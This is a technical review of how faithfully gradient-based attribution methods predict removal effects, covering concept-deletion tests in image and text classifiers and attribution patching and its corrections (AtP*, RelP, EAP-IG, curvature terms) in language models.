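Until recently, few of these results compared gradient times input with other methods on a removal test. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) included it in a comparison of eight methods on three convolutional networks and three image datasets. The paper's own method tries to keep the path of integrated gradients close to real images. It encodes the baseline and the image with an autoencoder, and at each step it moves the code entries with the smallest gradients towards the image's code. The scores are the pixel gradients along the decoded path, multiplied by the change in each pixel, so they are attributions to pixels rather than to the classifier's latent features.

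Their main metric, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The table shows averages for most of the methods, calculated from their results on the three networks.

| Method | How it chooses the path | Oxford Pets | Oxford Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | No path | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | Straight line between images | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
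| Enhanced integrated gradients | Straight line between codes | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.190 |
| Guided integrated gradients | Pixels with small gradients first | 0.426 | 0.233 | 0.272 |
| IG2 | Towards steeper gradients | 0.472 | 0.108 | 0.248 |
| Manifold-aligned guided | Code entries with small gradients first | 0.495 | 0.299 | 0.308 |

Gradient times input came last on Pets and ImageNet with every network, scoring roughly 70% to 75% as high as ordinary integrated gradients. On Flowers it beat IG2 and one other method with all three networks. These scores are poor but better than chance. A random ranking has an expected DiffID of zero if insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, because both curves are then computed on the same kinds of images. The finding that the plain gradient is no better than random in ROAR therefore does not extend to gradient times input in a direct removal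 test.

Kim and colleagues argue that subtracting the two curves cancels the distortion from unseen images. That seems optimistic, because blank images with a few pixels restored and real images with a few pixels missing are unusual in different ways. The gap to integrated gradients is probably real because it is consistent, but its size is uncertain.

Their results also only partly support the manifold account. Enhanced integrated gradients follows decoded images too, yet it scored below the ordinary straight-line path in all nine combinations of network and dataset. Staying near realistic images was not enough without also avoiding steep gradients. More accurate autoencoders did not lead to better scores either. With one of the networks, the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error gave the lowest DiffID on ImageNet.

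Kim and colleagues concede that their method still scores below Grad-CAM on ImageNet insertion. Grad-CAM is a smoothed form of gradient times activation in latent space, since it weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their averaged gradients. Its higher score may not be due to the deeper layer, because insertion tends to favour coarse, spread-out maps like those Grad-CAM produces.

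In Afifi's route-planning study, the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT came within 0.02 of each other on how often perturbing the top-ranked stop changed the decision, but they differed on what mattered. For the attention-based encoder, the gradient assigned about 60% of the total score to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to time windows. Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different accounts of a decision.

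The experiment does not quite establish that, because it perturbs whole stops, after adding up the absolute scores of all the features at each stop. It can show that the methods find equally influential stops, but not which method scores the individual features correctly. Similarly, removing everything at one token in a language model does not test the scores of the individual features there.

Part of the disagreement is also expected, because a gradient depends on units. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours divides the gradient by 60. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT cancel this factor because they multiply by the change in the feature, and gradient times input cancels it by multiplying by the input. This matters even more for neurons, which have no natural unit. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no output, but it divides the plain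 gradient by 10 while leaving gradient times input the same.

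## Removal tests on concepts inside classifiers

Removal tests can also target the concept coefficients of a hidden layer, by editing an activation instead of an image. Fel and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind on ResNet50, a convolutional image network. Their results favour the last block, where a theorem guarantees that gradient times input is exact. The results are much less informative about earlier blocks. Researchers who study text classifiers have mostly relied on the theorem instead of repeating the test.

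### Eight importance methods at four depths

The experiment covered ten ImageNet classes and the outputs of four successive blocks, B2 to B5. At each block the procedure was as follows:

1. Collect the activations of images from one class and extract a dictionary with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).
2. Replace each activation with its reconstruction and score every concept with each importance method.
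3. Set coefficients to zero, either in order of their scores or in random groups, and run the read-out on the edited reconstruction to obtain the deletion, insertion and muFidelity scores.

The paper's appendix defines nine importance methods, and the experiment used eight of them. The nine are saliency, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE, Sobol indices and HSIC. Sobol indices measure how much of the output's variance disappears when a concept no longer varies at random, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the output.

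On average, all three metrics improved towards the last block. Fel and colleagues plot a line for each method but give no numbers, and they discuss only the average in the text. Their written results therefore don't show how gradient times input ranks against integrated gradients or occlusion at B2, B3 or B4.

The average is also hard to interpret. After B5, ResNet50 only averages the activations over image positions and applies one linear layer. This read-out is linear, so the theorems imply that four of the methods must have a muFidelity of 1 at B5, at least on logits. The average could therefore rise between B4 and B5 simply because these four methods become exact.

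At least four of the eight methods fall outside the theorems, and some of them do badly even at B5, where VarGrad gives every concept a score of zero. Sobol indices lose the sign of each concept's contribution, because with a linear read-out they are proportional to its square. A concept that lowers the logit by 5 therefore ranks above one that raises it by 4, and removing the higher-ranked concept first raises the logit.

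Deletion scores from different blocks are not directly comparable. Suppose two concepts contribute 5 points each at one layer, and 9 and 1 at a later layer. Removing the concepts in the best possible order gives a deletion score of 5 at the first layer and 3 at the second. A lower score normally indicates more faithful attributions, but here it is lower only because one concept contributes most of the total. MuFidelity does not have this problem, so its improvement with depth is better evidence that attribution scores become more accurate in later layers.

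A more direct test would compare each concept's gradient-times-input score with its occlusion score, since the difference between them is the error of the gradient estimate.

### What zeroing a coefficient does to the activation

Setting coefficient $i$ to zero changes the reconstructed activation from $uV^\top$ to $uV^\top - u_i v_i^\top$. This subtracts the concept's direction $v_i$, scaled by its strength $u_i$, and may change every neuron in the layer. The dictionary affects whether the result resembles an activation the network produces on real images.

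Fel and colleagues used an out-of-distribution score to measure how realistic the reconstructions are. The score is based on the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activations, and a lower score means a more realistic reconstruction. The table gives their results for the last layers of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. The last column follows from the definition of each dictionary.

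| Dictionary | Out-of-distribution score | Share of coefficients at zero | Activation after removing one active concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 2.44, 0.36, 0.16 | 0%, 0%, 0% | May contain negative values |
| K-means | 1.76, 0.29, 0.15 | 95%, 95%, 95% | All zeros |
| NMF | 1.98, 0.29, 0.15 | 68%, 44%, 64% | Non-negative |

These scores describe reconstructions *before* any removal, and the difference between before and after is largest for K-means. K-means represents each activation by the centre of its cluster, so the reconstruction lies close to real data and gets the best score. But each activation has only one active concept, and removing it leaves the zero vector. The deletion test therefore has only one meaningful step, which ends in a state that the network probably never reaches on a real image.

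NMF is easier to defend than PCA. Its reconstruction is a sum of non-negative parts, so what remains after a removal is also non-negative, as activations after a ReLU must be. PCA reconstructions can contain negative values even before an edit.

Non-negativity still does not make an edited activation realistic. The K-means figure of 95% implies about 20 concepts per class, so on ResNet50 an image has about 11 active NMF concepts. If "dog's head" and "fur" are both strong in every image of a class, removing the head leaves a combination not found in that class. By the end of the deletion curve, all 11 concepts have been removed, and NMF reaches the same zero vector as K-means.

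This could be tested directly by recalculating the out-of-distribution score after each removal and comparing it with the scores of real activations from held-out images. The published table has no scores for real activations, so it does not show whether 0.29 is close to normal even for the unedited reconstructions.

Some researchers correct the edited activation instead. In a concept-deletion test, *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies a ReLU to the edited feature maps at every step, which removes negative values but also changes the intervention. For example, the activation $(3, 1)$ is 2 times the direction $(1, 1)$ plus 1 times $(1, -1)$. With read-out weights $(1, 1)$, gradient times input gives the first concept a score of 4. Subtracting that concept leaves $(1, -1)$, and the logit falls from 4 to 0, as predicted. With the ReLU, the activation becomes $(1, 0)$ and the logit falls only to 1. The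 score then overstates the drop, even though the model's read-out is linear, because the test adds a non-linear step.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests. They argue that nobody knows how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and that the edited activation may lie where a non-linear model behaves unpredictably. The first argument applies at every layer, since subtracting a direction that overlaps with other concepts also removes part of those concepts. The second is strong at B2 or B3, where many non-linear layers follow, but has little force at the final linear layer, the only one Kumar and Ahuja study.

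They also found that authors use the word "deletion" for different operations. Some methods paint image regions grey, others fill them in with plausible content, and one sets model weights to zero. Of the methods they reviewed, only CRAFT sets concept coefficients to zero, as in the ResNet50 experiment. Deletion scores from these papers therefore may not be comparable.

### Later comparisons at earlier layers

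*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) extends concept deletion to pairs of layers within ResNet50. It removes concepts at one layer and measures how well the activations at a later layer still align with a chosen concept's direction. Across 100 ImageNet images and six layers from the first stage to the last, integrated gradients gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than four other attribution methods. The paper reports no numerical margins.

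This is expected where non-linear layers remain, but the choice of output may also have helped. The test measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which cannot exceed 1. At perfect alignment every derivative of the cosine is zero, so gradient times input would assign zero to all the concepts that produced the alignment. This is the saturation problem again, and a logit has no such upper limit. The attributions and the test also concern slightly different quantities, since the attributions explain a weighted sum of the alignments at all positions, while the test's curves follow only the best-aligned position.

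The same paper shows how badly a dictionary can fit earlier layers. Its K-means variant had a relative reconstruction error of 0.37 at the earliest layer listed, 0.69 in the middle of the network and 0.51 near the end. The sparse autoencoders had errors between 1.25 and 1.90 at the six earlier layers and about 0.5 at the last two. An all-zero reconstruction has an error of 1, so at those six layers the autoencoders did worse than outputting all zeros. Any removal test that starts from such a reconstruction is run on a badly damaged model, however accurate the importance scores are.

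*FaCT* (2025) also found that the choice of importance method matters more at earlier layers. It uses B-cos networks, which compute each output as a weighted sum of features, with weights that depend on the input. A concept's contribution is its term in that sum. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and accuracy faster than removing them by saliency or Sobol indices, with larger gaps at earlier layers. Like gradient times input, the contributions multiply a concept's strength by a weight, whereas saliency leaves out the strength and Sobol indices leave out the sign. The comparison therefore supports including strength and sign, but it doesn't show whether gradient times input would have done as well.

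Other papers use the same curves to compare dictionaries. *FACE* (2025) reports deletion scores on a ResNet-34 of 0.89 for its own extraction method, 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for an older method, ICE. Higher is better in that paper, the reverse of the usual convention. The scores depend on which concepts a method finds as well as how it scores them, so they are not evidence for a particular importance method.

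### Exact scores in an explanation that omits too much

Kumar and Ahuja propose reconstructing the model's output instead of deleting concepts. For each class, they multiply each concept's coefficient by the importance the explanation assigns it, add the products, and compare the results with the model's actual logits and probabilities. Because they don't edit any activations, they avoid the question of whether edited activations are realistic.

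Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods on a ResNet50 fine-tuned to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. Their probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and reconstructed class probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Sparse autoencoders did best with 0.195. ICE scored 0.628 and CRAFT 0.878, although both usually identified the class the model predicted. They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, even at the final linear layer.

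This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the effect of removing a concept from a reconstruction, for one class. Kumar and Ahuja test whether five concepts per class are enough to recover the outputs for all classes. Much of the loss can come from the dictionary, especially when a method uses concepts extracted from one class to represent images of another.

Part of the loss can also come from the importance scores. If a concept's importance is the derivative of the logit, multiplying it by the concept's coefficient gives gradient times input, and at the last layer these products add up exactly to the reconstruction's logit minus the bias. CRAFT instead uses Sobol indices, which lie between 0 and 1 and have no sign, so the products could not match the logits even with a perfect dictionary. Using the gradient as the importance score for every method would test the dictionary more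 fairly.

Kumar and Ahuja also checked their measure by using the model's final-layer weights as concepts and assigning them random importances. The reconstructed output still matched the model's predicted class 97.5% of the time, but the probability error was 0.862. A test that checks only the predicted class can therefore miss badly wrong importance scores.

### ConSim and the move to text

The theorem's clearest influence on text classifiers is in *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). *ConSim* measures simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the classifier's answers on new texts. It uses a language model in place of human readers because human studies at this scale would be too expensive. It scores the concepts with gradient times input because Fel and colleagues had proved that method optimal at the penultimate layer, and because it is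 simple and efficient.

The experiment used four datasets: short biographies labelled by profession, two collections of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. The five classifiers were Llama-3-8B, two versions of DistilBERT and two versions of T5. Combining these with different dictionaries, prompts, numbers of concepts and random seeds gave 24,560 settings for the main reader, GPT-4o-mini.

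In the fullest version, the reader first received a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class, with each concept represented by a few words. It then saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and the concepts that mattered for each text. Finally, it had to predict the classifier's answers on 20 other texts without seeing any explanations. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so the reader could not succeed just by solving the original task.

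NMF ranked first overall, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. All three beat raw neurons and the condition with no explanation. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition did worse than no explanation. NMF also ranked first with two larger reader models on a subset of the settings.

The explanations helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, the reader apparently used its own knowledge of the task instead of the concepts.

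Poché and colleagues ranked ways of extracting concepts and ways of describing them, but they never compared importance methods. Gradient times input was the same in every setting, so neither its accuracy nor its advantage over other methods was under test. Several features of the design would also hide errors in the scores:

- The reader saw one of four symbols, from "−−" to "++", instead of a number.
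- Concepts with less than 5% of the total importance did not appear.
- A concept's importance for a class was its highest score on any text that the classifier assigned to that class. One unusual text can therefore determine it, and a concept gets a negative value only if it counts against the class in every such text.

Any guarantee from the theorem covers the scores for single texts, not this maximum over texts. Adding the single-text scores brought no clear benefit once the reader had the class-level explanation.

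### Is the read-out linear in these text models?

According to the appendix of *ConSim*, the read-out for Llama is the unembedding, restricted to the tokens that name the classes. The unembedding is the linear map from the last activation to a score for each possible next token. Everything before it belongs to the encoder.

The case is less clear for DistilBERT and T5. Poché and colleagues say they split every model at the penultimate layer, which for DistilBERT gives the activation of a special token that summarises the text. But the standard DistilBERT classifier in the HuggingFace library, which they used, passes that activation through a linear layer and a ReLU before the final linear layer. If the split is at the summary token, the read-out contains a ReLU and the theorem does not apply.

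The split seems to have been before this ReLU, because they list NMF as unavailable for ordinary DistilBERT. NMF needs non-negative activations, and after the ReLU they would already have been non-negative. To use NMF, they built a second version with an extra ReLU just before the chosen layer and fine-tuned it. The extra ReLU makes the activations non-negative but does not make the rest of the classifier linear. The standard T5 classifier has a hyperbolic tangent between its last two linear layers, and they do not say whether the split is before or after it.

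The scores may still be close to the removal effects, since one small non-linear layer need not cause large errors, but the theorem does not imply this. Poché and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They assume that the argument for the penultimate layer carries over from vision models to language models, but say that it might not.

Transformers, the type of network behind all these text models, usually have some negative activations, which rules out the dictionary for which zero is easiest to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja left ICE and CRAFT out of their tests on a vision transformer for the same reason. One can add a ReLU and retrain the model, as in ConSim, but the explanations then describe the modified model. With other dictionaries, zero can have a different meaning. In ConSim's versions of PCA and independent component analysis, setting all coefficients to zero produces the average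 activation, so removing a concept sets it to its average instead of taking it away.

### Current practice on transformers

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) turns this approach into a software library for language models. It offers two importance scores for concepts, the gradient alone and the gradient times the coefficient. For word attributions, it also provides integrated gradients, occlusion and several other methods, along with insertion and deletion tests, but it does not yet connect these to concepts. Its concept metrics cover reconstruction, sparsity, stability and simulatability, so users cannot run a removal test on concept scores with the built-in tools.

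The library also lets users split a model at almost any layer, and it does not restrict gradient times input to the layers where it is exact. One of its examples extracts concepts at layer 5 of Qwen3-0.6B, far from the output, but stops before the scoring step. The accompanying paper does tell users not to treat explanations as ground truth and to confirm them with further tests, including ablations.

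Work on vision transformers has a similar gap. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compares TCAV, a score based on the gradient along a concept's direction, with a version that also uses the model's attention weights. According to the paper, neither can be considered the ground truth. Both scores are meant to measure sensitivity to a concept, not the effect of removing it.

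For text classifiers, the missing test would need very little computing. When the split is at the summary token, only two small layers remain to run. Even with 500 concepts, the largest number in ConSim, occlusion needs 501 passes through those layers for each text. Anyone who uses gradient times input there can also calculate the exact effect of removing each concept and report how far the two differ.

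## Interventions on the activations of language models

Researchers who study how language models work routinely change an activation inside the model, measure the effect on the output, and compare it with the effect predicted from a gradient. This comparison is missing for text classifiers.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In a common task, indirect object identification (IOI), one prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The other prompt swaps the names, so the right answer changes. Researchers run the model on both prompts, then rerun it on the first while overwriting one internal activation with its value from the second. The resulting change in the output is the effect of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching*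 (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the procedure, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

Write $a$ for the original activation, $a'$ for its replacement and $F$ for the output as a function of that activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect with a gradient instead of running the model again:

$$F(a') - F(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot\nabla F(a).$$

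If the replacement is zero, the right side becomes $-a\cdot\nabla F(a)$, which is gradient times input summed over the entries of the activation, with the sign reversed. Attribution patching is therefore gradient times input with the second prompt's activation as the baseline. Tests of one method are informative about the other, although the size of the error depends on how far the replacement is from the original activation and how much the output curves between the two.

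*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared replacing an activation with zero to replacing it with an activation from an unrelated prompt. Zero gave the larger error in four of five comparisons, and its error ranged from 9% to 19% across all five. On IOI in GPT-2, the median relative error was 13.2% for zero and 4.9% for the other prompt. The exception was Pythia-410M, an open research model with 410 million parameters, where the median errors were 9.4% and 13.3%. Results for ordinary attribution patching therefore probably make gradient times input look slightly more accurate than it is.

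Attribution patching, the gradient estimate, needs far less computation than patching each component separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so patching every head once takes 1,024 runs, plus one run for each of the two original prompts. Attribution patching covers all the heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 4 forward passes instead of 1,026. The difference grows with the number of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all would take a month. If the replacement activations are zero, the estimate does not need the second prompt.

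### Early successes and failures

The language models in these tests are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately with thousands of neurons. Before a layer takes the residual stream as input, a normalisation step (LayerNorm or a variant) rescales it to a standard size.

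*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) recounts Nanda's finding that the gradient estimate of a patch's effect failed notably on the residual stream and the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Nanda attributed the failure on the residual stream mainly to the large activations and the normalisation. Suppose the residual stream is $(3, 4)$, and the next step scales it to length 1 and takes the first entry, which gives 0.6. A patch changes the stream to $(4, -3)$, which has the same length, so the output rises to 0.8 and the true effect is 0.2. But the gradient at the original point is $(0.128, -0.096)$, and multiplying it by the change $(1, -7)$ gives an estimate of 0.8, four times the true effect.

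Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, the gradient becomes $(0.2, 0)$ and the estimate is exactly 0.2. This works whenever the patch preserves the length, which is plausible for activations from two similar prompts. Patching a single head or neuron changes the stream much less than replacing all of it, so the ordinary gradient should work better for these smaller patches.

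Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. They removed the edges with the smallest estimated effects to find the circuit, the part of the network responsible for a task. The method outperformed all existing automated approaches and needed only two forward passes and one backward pass. This shows that the estimates rank edges usefully, which is possible even if many of them are the wrong size.

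### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects when components are checked by real patching in order of estimated effect. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. This measure penalises missed components heavily but false alarms barely at all, because each false alarm can be ruled out with a single check. It also ignores the sign of an effect.

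They traced many of the missed components to saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a softmax turns the results into weights. When a weight is close to zero or one, the softmax is almost flat. If only one key varies, the weight is a logistic function of that key's match with the query. Suppose the match is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the other. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02, so the head's key seems irrelevant.

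The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the example, it recovers the full 0.88 drop in the attention weight.

How often saturation matters depends on what one patches. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) patched a model's entire state at one position and found that 90% of the effect remained when all the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in attention.

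A second cause of missed components is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' fix, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the indirect effect runs through a single layer of a ten-layer model, the estimate is 10 when that layer is blocked, 0 when the component's own layer is blocked and 0.1 in the other eight cases. The formula divides the total by nine, which gives 1.2. This is close to the true value of 1, but partly by luck. GradDrop is meant to move the component up the list. Because it averages absolute values, it cannot show whether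 the component raises or lowers the output. It also needs one backward pass per layer.

The evidence that cancellation between direct and indirect effects causes these errors is mixed. Two of the three most badly missed neurons that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so its error, at least, must have another explanation, such as two indirect effects that cancel.

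The two repairs together are called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues show the gain as curves rather than a single number. For attention, most of the gain came from the softmax repair. GradDrop helped mainly on single prompts, because cancellation varies between prompts and averaging over many of them reduces its impact. For neuron effects averaged over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching.

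Zhang and Wang later tested AtP\* on Pythia-410M, where it lowered the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but on neurons only from 35.2% to 33.8%. They had to write their own implementation, and the GradDrop they describe suppresses gradients where a component's activation region changes, whereas the original blocks one layer at a time. These figures therefore may not fairly measure the original method.

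### Averaging the gradient over a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov developed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), and it handles saturation more generally. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the token embeddings (the input vectors) of the two prompts, then multiplies this average by the change in the activation at the start of each edge.

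EAP-IG requires modest additional compute because it uses the same path for all the edges. On GPT-2, with 32,491 edges and 100 examples, Zhang and Wang measured a runtime of 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG and 1.6 seconds for the single-gradient version.

However, EAP-IG moves all activations along the path together, so it divides the effects of interactions between components among them, much as integrated gradients split the product $u_1u_2$ between its factors in the earlier example. Its scores may therefore differ from the effects of patching one component at a time, even with many steps.

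To estimate the effect of a single patch, one would move one component along its path and hold the others fixed. In Zhang and Wang's tests on attention heads, doing this in 10 steps lowered the error on the five most influential heads from 18.1% to 3.3% for IOI in GPT-2, and from 14.8% to 3.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But it is impractical as a shortcut, since for Llama-3.1-8B it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, ten times the number of forward passes that exact patching needs.

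The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a standard test for methods that locate circuits, is closer to the purpose of EAP-IG. It keeps circuits of different sizes and measures how faithfully each one reproduces the model's behaviour. This requires many interventions at once, so a good result does not imply that each component's score is accurate.

GIM, another gradient method, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and is meant for the kind of edge-level faithfulness the benchmark measures. When Zhang and Wang tested it on single heads, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Circuit scores are therefore a poor guide for choosing a method to predict the effect of removing one feature.

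### Relevance patching

In relevance patching (RelP), Jafari and colleagues kept the formula of attribution patching but replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP changes only the backward pass, so like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the length in each normalisation as a constant, as Nanda had suggested, and each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. Where a layer multiplies two signals, RelP gives each signal half of the gradient. For linear layers, its rule is the same as gradient times input.

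They compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, with the difference between the two names' logits as the output. The table gives the correlations with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
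| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

RelP did better than plain attribution patching in every case except attention in GPT-2 Small. The plain method was already good for attention in six of the eight models but poor for most MLP outputs. The example with constant length would lead us to expect the improvement on the residual stream. Both methods did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the results for small models may not hold for larger ones.

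A few very large effects can dominate these correlations, so a single badly estimated layer could account for a value as low as 0.01 or 0.20. In GPT-2 Small and Large, the first MLP layer is one of the places where the gradient-based estimates are visibly wrong. Like muFidelity, the correlations are also unaffected by errors of scale.

RelP also depends on the choice of rules. Jafari and colleagues did not use a special rule for attention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses RelP but treats the attention weights as constants. A query or key can affect the output only by changing those weights, so this version gives every query and key a score of zero. It therefore cannot find the components that the ordinary gradient misses when attention is saturated.

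### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors themselves instead of correlations. They also added the next term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

$$(a'-a)\cdot\nabla F(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. The extra term corrects for curvature and needs one more backward pass. The table shows median relative errors.

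| Component | Models | Gradient estimate | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4.1%, 5.1%, 5.4%, 7.4% | 1.1%, 1.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% |
| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 Small | 35.2%, 35.4%, 32.8% | 11.7%, 15.6%, 12.1% |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4.3%, 6.2% | 4.0%, 6.1% |
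| Residual stream | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Small | 45.4%, 42.1% | 13.6%, 14.2% |
| Output of an MLP layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The two rows for neurons are the most useful for anyone choosing latent features. Kramár and colleagues note that real patching has the same effect whether one patches a neuron before or after its activation function, but the gradient-based estimate is more accurate after it. In Pythia-410M, attributing to the later point cuts the error by a factor of eight with no extra computation.

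This also casts doubt on Zhang and Wang's main diagnosis, that the errors come mostly from the rest of the network and not from the non-linearity at the patched component. For neurons, most of the error disappears once their own activation function is out of the way. Zhang and Wang support their claim by showing that the curvature of the activation function, $\sigma''(z)$, hardly correlates with the curvature of the model's output. But by the chain rule, the output's curvature with respect to $z$ is

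$$F'(a)\,\sigma''(z) + F''(a)\,\sigma'(z)^2, \qquad a = \sigma(z).$$

The activation function's curvature contributes to the error only when multiplied by $F'(a)$, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. A weak correlation between the error and $\sigma''(z)$ alone therefore provides little evidence about where the error comes from.

The median errors also don't reflect the errors on the components that matter most. On the five heads with the largest effects, the error relative to the full range of effects was between 15% and 22% for IOI in all five models tested, and between 42% and 69% for factual completion. The gradient underestimates the effect of one GPT-2 head, which responds to repeated names, by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranks 27th by the gradient but 7th by its true effect.

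The linear approximation probably does not account for all of the error on factual completion. Integrated gradients along a head's own path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, as Zhang and Wang point out. Yet on Gemma-2-2B it lowered the error only from 51.7% to 40.6%, and a five-step version of the curvature correction lowered it only to 40.7%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 steps did not help either. That two different corrections level off at almost the same error suggests some mismatch between the effect being estimated and the effect measured by patching.

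The paper's quick calculation of the curvature term also brings in unwanted interactions between components, because it multiplies $H$ by the patches of all components at once and then reads off each component's share. For the product $u_1u_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the plain gradient correctly predicts a change of −6 when either feature is set to zero, but the quick calculation adds 3 and predicts −3. Calculating each component's term separately would avoid this error but requires more computation.

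The curvature term also doesn't help when the read-out consists of linear maps and ReLUs, because the read-out's second derivative is zero away from the kinks. The errors in the earlier saturation and threshold cases would therefore remain.

### Correcting the estimates with a few real patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take a simpler approach. On a given prompt, attribution patching's errors tend to have the same sign for many components. They therefore actually patch a small sample of components and add the sample's median error to all the other estimates. They use the remaining compute to patch the components with the largest estimated effects.

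In Gemma-2-9B, running real patches on 256 of up to 14,336 neurons per layer lowered the mean error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The total remaining error was about 1% of the total effect. The method also lowered the error by 14% to 18% in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The sample must be representative, because the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings when the median error came from the largest estimates instead.

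Each component's error also tends to be similar from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on some factual prompts lowered the error in average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79%. But the same procedure raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, so it is worth testing the corrections on a few held-out prompts before relying on them.

### Depth is an unreliable guide

A component near the output has fewer non-linear steps after it, and the effect is visible in GPT-2. Zhang and Wang's median estimate of how quickly the curvature changes along a patch fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, and they found the curvature correction nearly unnecessary for heads in the last few layers. Gemma-2-2B, however, showed no clear trend with depth. In Pythia-410M, the warning signs for IOI were concentrated in the middle layers, 11 to 15 of 24.

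Gradient times input can be inaccurate even in the last layer. For neurons before the activation function in the final layer of Pythia-410M, the error was still 33% for a single logit, although only the activation function, a linear map and the final normalisation lie between such a neuron and that logit.

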